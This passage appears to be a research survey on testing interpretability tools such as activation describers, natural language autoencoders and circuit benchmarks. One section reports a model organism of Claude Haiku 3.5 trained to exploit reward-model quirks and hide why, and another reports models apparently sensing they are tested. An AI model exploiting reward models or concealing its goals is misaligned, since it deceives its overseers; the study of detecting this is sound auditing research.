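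The data had three versions. In the first, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts between people. In the third, they made up both the names and the facts, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama.

| Facts the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
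|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first version, LIT seemed to extract facts from the target that weren't in the text. In the shuffled version, LIT named the country that the target had learned for only 3% of people and the country that fit the person's name for 94%, so its answers were guesses based on the name. Patchscopes' 0.12 in this version probably reflects its many attempts, since a text-only model with as many attempts averaged 0.08.

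The researchers also tried the reverse, with a describer that had learned made-up facts and a target that hadn't. LIT's answers still matched those facts 27% of the time on average. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for some of the matches.

The zeros in the third version are harder to interpret. The target could recall 50% to 92% of the made-up facts when asked for them, but its activation on "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not encode his favourite food. In a related experiment with the same kind of prompt, a linear probe identified only 18% to 38% of the attributes. The 94% result doesn't have this weakness, because the describer gave a definite answer that contradicted what the target had learned.

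### Planted secrets and hidden goals

Later describers do better when the target model contains a secret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that oracles are hard to evaluate because they could answer from reconstructed text. Karvonen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training each oracle on the original model and then applying it, unchanged, to fine-tuned versions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) notes that these oracles recovered secrets that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

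Bazzani and Mossing use the same design with 20 versions of Qwen3-8B that each keep a secret word. An NLA trained on the original model describes the activation at the start of the reply, and a judge model gets three guesses at the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target, which makes the approach practical.

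If the describer's weights don't contain the secret word, naming it is strong evidence that the information came from the activation. But it is little evidence that the other sentences in the description are accurate. A judge allowed three guesses may also guess the word from a description that only roughly matches its theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more ambitious test with a weaker control. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Synthetic documents about an invented research paper had taught it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit most of these preferences and conceal the reason. AI agents with access to an NLA could discover the goal without searching the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. But the NLA started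 as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so the describer had learned about the goal too. Li and colleagues' reverse experiment shows that a describer can report such knowledge even when the target lacks it.

The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific preferences but not reward models, so the omission of a goal from a description is weak evidence that the goal is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes another reason for omissions. Fine-tuned oracles can come to miss particular concepts that are present in the activation.

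### Information the target doesn't report

A describer could also be useful by revealing information that the target has picked up from a text but can't state when asked. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with a blog author's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They removed texts that gave the answer away, and asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than the text itself.

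This result is better than LIT's because the describer beat a text-only baseline that used the same model and many prompts. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The clues were therefore in the text, and a describer could in principle recover them and draw its own conclusion.

Some facts about a model can't be determined from the text. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one answer. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The prompts look alike, so a reader can tell the cases apart only by running the model again without the hint. On one set of questions, a linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B (0.5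 is chance). Yet none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

The NLAs that Bazzani and Mossing trained also stopped improving early on a similar test, and the two researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probe results suggest that the description can be the bottleneck. However, the probe had an advantage in this comparison because Denamganaï trained it for this one question.

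### Swapping in another activation

If a description depends on the activation, it should change when the describer receives the activation from a different text. This test is the counterpart of shuffling explanations between units. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies it by swapping the activation while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed, then checking whether their ranking changes.

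Denamganaï used swaps to measure how much a description helps a reader. Qwen2.5-7B processed 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and the NLA described its activation near the end of each one. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true statements and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A judge model then read the NLA description and picked the statement that it supported. The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true one, with ties counting as half. To find out how much the statements give away by themselves, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation. The gain is

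$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{score with the wrong description}}{1 - \text{score with the wrong description}}.$$

The judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma-3-12B the gain was 26%. When the judge was given the conversation itself, the gain was almost 100% for both models. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better than the NLA, with a gain of 19%, but Denamganaï gave it only the generic request "Describe this text", which wasn't among its training questions.

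The same judge did much better when the false statements came from other conversations, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. The descriptions contained enough to recognise a conversation but little of the detail needed to tell which statements about it were true. A false description can therefore pass a swap test by getting the topic right. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still fits a passage on Korean history better than a description of a recipe does.

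### Rebuilding the activation from the description

A high FVE shows that a description contains enough information for the reconstructor to approximate the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this tests whether the description identifies the state, and that a sentence can identify a state while describing it wrongly.

Denamganaï gives a short proof. Let $V$ be the describer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any reversible rewriting of texts, such as one that exchanges "war" and "peace" everywhere. If the describer applies $\sigma$ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

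$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

The rebuilt activation is identical, so the FVE is unchanged, but a person who reads the text would now believe the opposite of the truth. Even a perfect FVE doesn't guarantee that the words have their normal meanings.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But a description in plain English can be false too. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. After training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

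Researchers can also test individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changes one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a public NLA and measures how much the reconstruction changes. Only about 1.5% to 2.9% of the 1,517 claims had an effect larger than a threshold of 0.05. This is a lower bound, because the test can miss small effects, but it suggests that the score comes from the gist of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

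Higher FVE doesn't reliably make descriptions more useful, either. In Bazzani and Mossing's training runs, all measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the target solved maths problems and when a book was written. Quoting the input can improve reconstruction without explaining anything. An experimental NLA that received activations from 12 tokens copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard one.

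### Editing the description

An NLA also allows a causal test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change to the target's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, the word that the model went on to use as its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They computed the difference between the two reconstructions, $\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$, and added it to the model's state:

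$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the edit worked about half the time. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer known to be involved in planning rhymes.

Success shows that the reconstructor can translate words into a direction that changes the model's output in the expected way. As with other steering, this is evidence that the direction can control the output, not that the model normally uses it. Even if the original description wrongly mentioned a cat, changing "cat" to "mouse" would still produce a vector that pushes the model towards mice.

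A second experiment avoids naming the desired output. The prompt asked for an odd number but also indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, which produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may simply have the same effect as adding a line about a penalty for even numbers to the prompt. The state clearly influences the answer, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

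They raise a similar objection to the NLA's reports that Claude suspects a test. Such reports appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. They became more common when researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to become less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. The NLA evidently detects something that differs between tests and normal use. But a state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial would respond to these changes in the same way as a belief about being tested.

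### How much detail describers invent

Descriptions often contain details that the input contradicts. Denamganaï quotes a 2026 evaluation by Blank and colleagues, which found at least one such claim in "nearly every NLA readout" from Qwen3.6-27B. In Zhang and Turner's standard NLA, a judge model rated only 7.6% of statements plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported better results for Opus 4.6, where most claims were at least related to the text and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The studies used different models and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

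Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

Activation oracles have similar problems. One oracle invented a story about memorable brand names to explain a model's answer about electronic locks. Rewording a question could also shift an oracle's scores by 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers from public Qwen3 oracles were too generic to check.

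Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. A judge compares each description with the text and several possible continuations, and scores it from 1 to 9. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. Using it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little added vagueness. The judge is instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state when scoring, since nobody can check them against a text. The reward therefore acts directly only on claims that a reader could check, and any improvement in the rest would have to come from generalisation.

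## Units and models whose correct explanation is known

Researchers could check a describer's guess at a secret word because they had planted the word. They can test other explanation methods the same way, by building a unit or a whole network with a known explanation and checking whether a method recovers it. In real models, they can choose a task for which some of the relevant information is already known, which lets them check part of an explanation.

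### Functions with a known description

The simplest artificial unit is a short program. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, generated more than 2,000 functions for testing systems that describe neurons. OpenAI's neuron project had used only 19 artificial neurons for this purpose. Some of the functions transform numbers or strings. Others imitate neurons that respond to a concept, such as "road transport". For these, a language model called Vicuna judges whether a word belongs to the concept, and the function returns

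$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to "yes" and "no". The researchers also added complications found in real networks. For example, 60 functions respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might, and some factual functions have exceptions, such as one that gives the capital of any country outside South America.

The describer cannot see the program, but it can try inputs and look at the outputs. In one run, GPT-4 found that the "road transport" function returned 0.98 for "car" and 0.13 for "train". It still described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which is too broad because it includes trains.

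GPT-4's success rate depended heavily on the scoring method, because many of its descriptions were good enough to recognise a function but not to reproduce it. For each string function, it wrote a description and code. It succeeded on 82% of the functions when a judge model had to use the description to pick the matching example out of three, but on only 23% when the researchers ran the code and compared its outputs with the correct ones.

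The agents also had difficulty choosing good inputs. GPT-4 succeeded on 56% of the concept functions when it chose all the inputs itself, and on 89% when the researchers gave it ten words, two of them related to the concept. Agents tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids.

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, but it used a 2023 model, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting limitation is that the functions are not part of a network, so FIND can test only claims about what activates a unit. The answer key for the concept functions is also approximate because it relies on Vicuna's judgement. For example, the "road transport" function returned only 0.41 for "bicycle", so even the official description does not fit it perfectly.

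### Generated images of a named concept

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's label using pictures of the labelled concept made by an image generator. The network processes these pictures along with ordinary photographs, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on the two sets. One score, AUC, is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference, measured in standard deviations.

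The correct label for an output neuron of an image classifier is known, because it is the name of the neuron's class. In four classifiers, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

A random label is usually far from the truth, so this comparison is easy to pass and doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish "goldfish" from "fish". Both scores also failed the missing-labels test by Oikarinen and colleagues, so they can favour labels that are too narrow.

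Kopf and colleagues also used CoSy to compare labelling methods on hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. Labels from a method called MILAN had an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.65, depending on the model, while two other methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, mostly scored above 0.8. Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas" or "nothing", are too vague for an image generator to depict well, which may partly explain the low scores. INVERT may have had an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method tested with CoSy, also generates images of candidate concepts, so the benchmark resembles part of the method being tested.

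### Transformers compiled from programs

The meaning of every internal value in a compiled transformer is known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly correspond to transformer layers. Tracr lists the program's variables and the values they can take, turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and assigns these to layers in the right order. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

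One of the example programs calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP first computes a variable `is_x`, and an attention layer then averages it over the tokens up to that point:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Researchers can use this small network to test whether a method distinguishes information the network uses from information it only encodes. After the MLP, the residual stream encodes whether a token is "x" in two dimensions, the new variable `is_x` and the original record of the token. A probe could read the answer from either one, but the attention layer reads only `is_x`. Setting the original record to zero after the MLP would therefore not change the output.

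Compiled models can also show that different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One applies a single rule to the pair, and the other checks each letter separately and combines the results. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters, so only a method that examines internal states could tell the programs apart.

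The main weakness of Tracr models is that they look unlike trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and no features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked when compressed from 14 dimensions to 6.

For a program that sorts numbers, however, compression made the key unreliable. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The program stores each number's target position as a category, with a separate dimension for each possible position, but the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The output of a method that correctly reported this would not match the key.

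### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, take a different route to realism. They train a new transformer to carry out the same steps as a compiled one, after deciding which of its attention heads and MLPs should correspond to each part of the original. These chosen parts form the circuit. Training has three goals:

- The new network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.
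- An interchange intervention on a part of the circuit has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the compiled network.
- An interchange intervention on any part outside the circuit leaves the answer unchanged.

Earlier work by Geiger's group had used only the first two goals, which aren't enough. Suppose, for example, that a network should compute $3x + 2$ and does so by adding three parts, $A = 3x + 2$, $B = x$ and $C = -x$. Only $A$ belongs to the intended circuit. On the input 1, the output is $5 + 1 - 1 = 5$. Copying $A$ into this run from a run on the input 2 gives $8 + 1 - 1 = 8$, as intended. But copying only $B$ gives $5 + 2 - 1 = 6$, so a part outside the circuit can affect the answer. A test that intervened only on $A$ would give this network a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

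InterpBench contains 86 networks, including a small one for naming the person who receives something. Gupta and colleagues trained the main 16 until both kinds of intervention had the intended result in every validation example, then used them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from one version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, but the basic version did poorly.

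The training procedure may have caused some of these differences. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect performance, and this could have put the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The answer key may also be partly wrong. Replacing the parts outside the circuit with their averages did not affect the output, but setting them to zero did. This could mean that the circuits are incomplete, or just that zero ablation is unreliable.

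Producing many such networks is also hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more combinations of model and task, but only 8 passed its check that the new network had reproduced the original.

### Artificial data for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench networks have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers can instead generate artificial activations without a network, by adding up a few known directions at a time. They then train an SAE on these activations and count how many of the directions it recovers.

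Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment of this kind from the 2026 work that introduced Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), a way of training SAEs. The data came from 128 features, and a feature counted as recovered if its alignment with a learned direction was at least 0.9. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number $K$ of features active on each input, recovered 98.4% of the true features with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$. GBA recovered all 128 features when its assumptions about how often features occur covered the true range, but only 3.9% when they didn't.

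An SAE can therefore miss most of the true features because of one poorly chosen setting. With a real language model, nobody knows the right value of $K$ or how often each feature should occur, and there is no list of true features to reveal the mistake. The percentages don't apply to language models, whose activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions.

### Known attributes in GPT-2

For a well-studied task in a real model, researchers can use what they know about the inputs to build a reference set of features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the GPT-2 Small task in which John gives something to Mary. Three attributes describe each prompt: the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names first appear. The feature for an attribute value $v$ is the average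 activation on prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_v = \bar{a}_v - \bar{a}.$$

Changing the recipient from Mary to Anna then means replacing one feature with another, $a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}$. To check that these features were good enough to serve as a reference, the researchers compared each edit with copying the activations from a prompt that had the new value. The model predicted the same next word under both methods in more than 80% of cases.

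SAEs did worse. With SAEs trained on prompts from the task, the researchers could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they had to edit more features. With SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to edit 32 or more features to get a noticeable effect. These SAEs did only about as well as SAEs trained on the task with a frozen random decoder, a baseline that Korznikov and colleagues later recommended. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may exist.

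The reference features also revealed an error that would be hard to notice without them. One attention head uses both the giver's name and the recipient's name, and removing either one changes the model's score by about the same amount. SAEs trained on this head found many features for individual recipients but few for individual givers, so a researcher who relied on the SAEs might conclude that the head ignores the giver. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion and suspect that it happens because the recipient's features are slightly larger. They reproduced the effect in small artificial models.

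The quality of this key depends on the three attributes that the researchers chose. A different set of features could describe the same computation equally well, so Makelov and colleagues first tested whether SAE features can control the output, without interpreting them. For the giver's name, even this test was often uninformative, because making no edit gave nearly the same results as the correct edit.

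### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find a part of a model's state that holds one attribute of an entity separately from its other attributes. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. The correct explanation is only partly known, because the researchers know facts such as a city's country and language, but not where or how a model stores them.

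Suppose a method proposes a subspace for a city's country. A test with Paris and Tokyo goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the subspace's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of" with that value copied in at "Paris". The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Run it on "People in Paris speak" with the same value copied in. The answer should still be French.

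The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute as intended. The Iso score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. For a city's country, these are language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The final score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}}{2}.$$

The table shows results for the country attribute in Llama 2 7B, on cities that were not in the methods' training data. I calculated the last column from the other two.

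| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55.2% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |

DAS was best at making the model place Paris in Japan, but it usually changed other facts about the city too. Its training rewards only the intended change. Multi-task DAS is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged. That objective closely matches the benchmark's score, which partly explains the method's lead.

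Even multi-task DAS couldn't fully separate country from language, although it could separate language from continent. All five methods trained with information about the attributes struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. The model may compute a city's language from its country. If so, changing Paris's country to Japan would naturally change its language to Japanese too, even though that counts as wrong under the answer key.

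An intervention that does nothing can also score nearly 50% on Disentangle, the average of Iso and Cause. It leaves nearly every attribute unchanged, so Iso is close to 100% and Cause is close to zero. Over all five types of entity, the SAE averaged 48.6% on unseen entities, which is about the same score. The SAE did change some attributes, so its score doesn't mean that it found nothing, but the average alone can't distinguish it from an intervention that does nothing. *PLOT* (2026) raises the same problem with earlier tests and reports accuracy separately for swaps that should change the variable and swaps that shouldn't.

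### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) brings such tasks together in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding variables, such as a city's country. In the variable track, entrants submit a location in the network and a "featurizer", a function that rewrites the state there as a set of features. The benchmark swaps the relevant features between inputs and measures whether the output changes as predicted. In the original results, DAS did best and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons.

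*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests MFA, which learns its features without being given the variables and describes regions of activation space as well as directions. MFA beat DAS at finding a city's continent, and in Llama 3.1 8B it came within two points of DAS on the other tasks tested. A supervised step was still used to choose which of MFA's features to swap.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear functions improved substantially on earlier methods in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. Given what Sutter and colleagues found about non-linear maps, these gains are hard to interpret without running the same functions on untrained copies of the models.

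Some of the tasks also leave little room to measure success. One uses GPT-2 Small and the prompts about John and Mary to test two variables from the earlier circuit analysis, the position and the identity of the repeated name. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that for one of these variables, doing nothing comes within a point of the highest possible accuracy. The benchmark therefore scores this task by how closely the model's confidence matches a value predicted by a simplified linear model of the task, so this part of the key is itself a hypothesis about GPT-2.

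### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

Success on a model built to have a known explanation is weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary model. Tracr gives each variable its own axes, so a method that looks only at single neurons could do very well on Tracr models and still fail on a network with superposition. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes to remove this shortcut and advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

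The weights of InterpBench networks have a similar distribution to those of normally trained networks. In 11 tasks, the circuits that ACDC found in InterpBench networks also behaved more like those it found in normally trained networks than the circuits it found in Tracr networks did. But each InterpBench network performs only one small task, whereas a language model has to use the same parts for many tasks.

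A benchmark can also mark a correct explanation wrong if its answer key records only one of several good descriptions. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found many valid circuits in one tiny network. The third training goal in InterpBench reduces this problem by stopping parts outside the circuit from affecting the model's output, but it doesn't determine how the parts inside the circuit store information. In the compressed sorting model, it would still be true that a particular layer computes the target position, but not that the layer stores the position as a category. Researchers need to decide which of these claims the benchmark should test.

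Researchers can also tune their methods to a benchmark's score when they use it repeatedly. RAVEL keeps some entities and sentence templates out of training, which guards against memorising the answers, but researchers can still choose an objective that suits the benchmark. RAVEL and MIB already report whole-state patching, the baseline that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend for detecting effects of the objective.

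A method's failure on a model whose correct explanation is known can be more informative than its success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny network with a single task won't find the right one in a large language model either. This argument is persuasive when the cause of the failure would also be present in the larger model. For example, if an SAE misses features in clean artificial data because $K$ is wrong, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on real activations, where choosing $K$ is harder.

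The argument is weaker when a method fails because of something peculiar to the built model. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. Basic edge attribution patching, for example, may have failed on InterpBench because the gradients were unusually small. Researchers could test this by training versions of the same network with the same circuit but larger gradients. If the method then succeeds, its original failure is weak evidence that it would fail on ordinary models.
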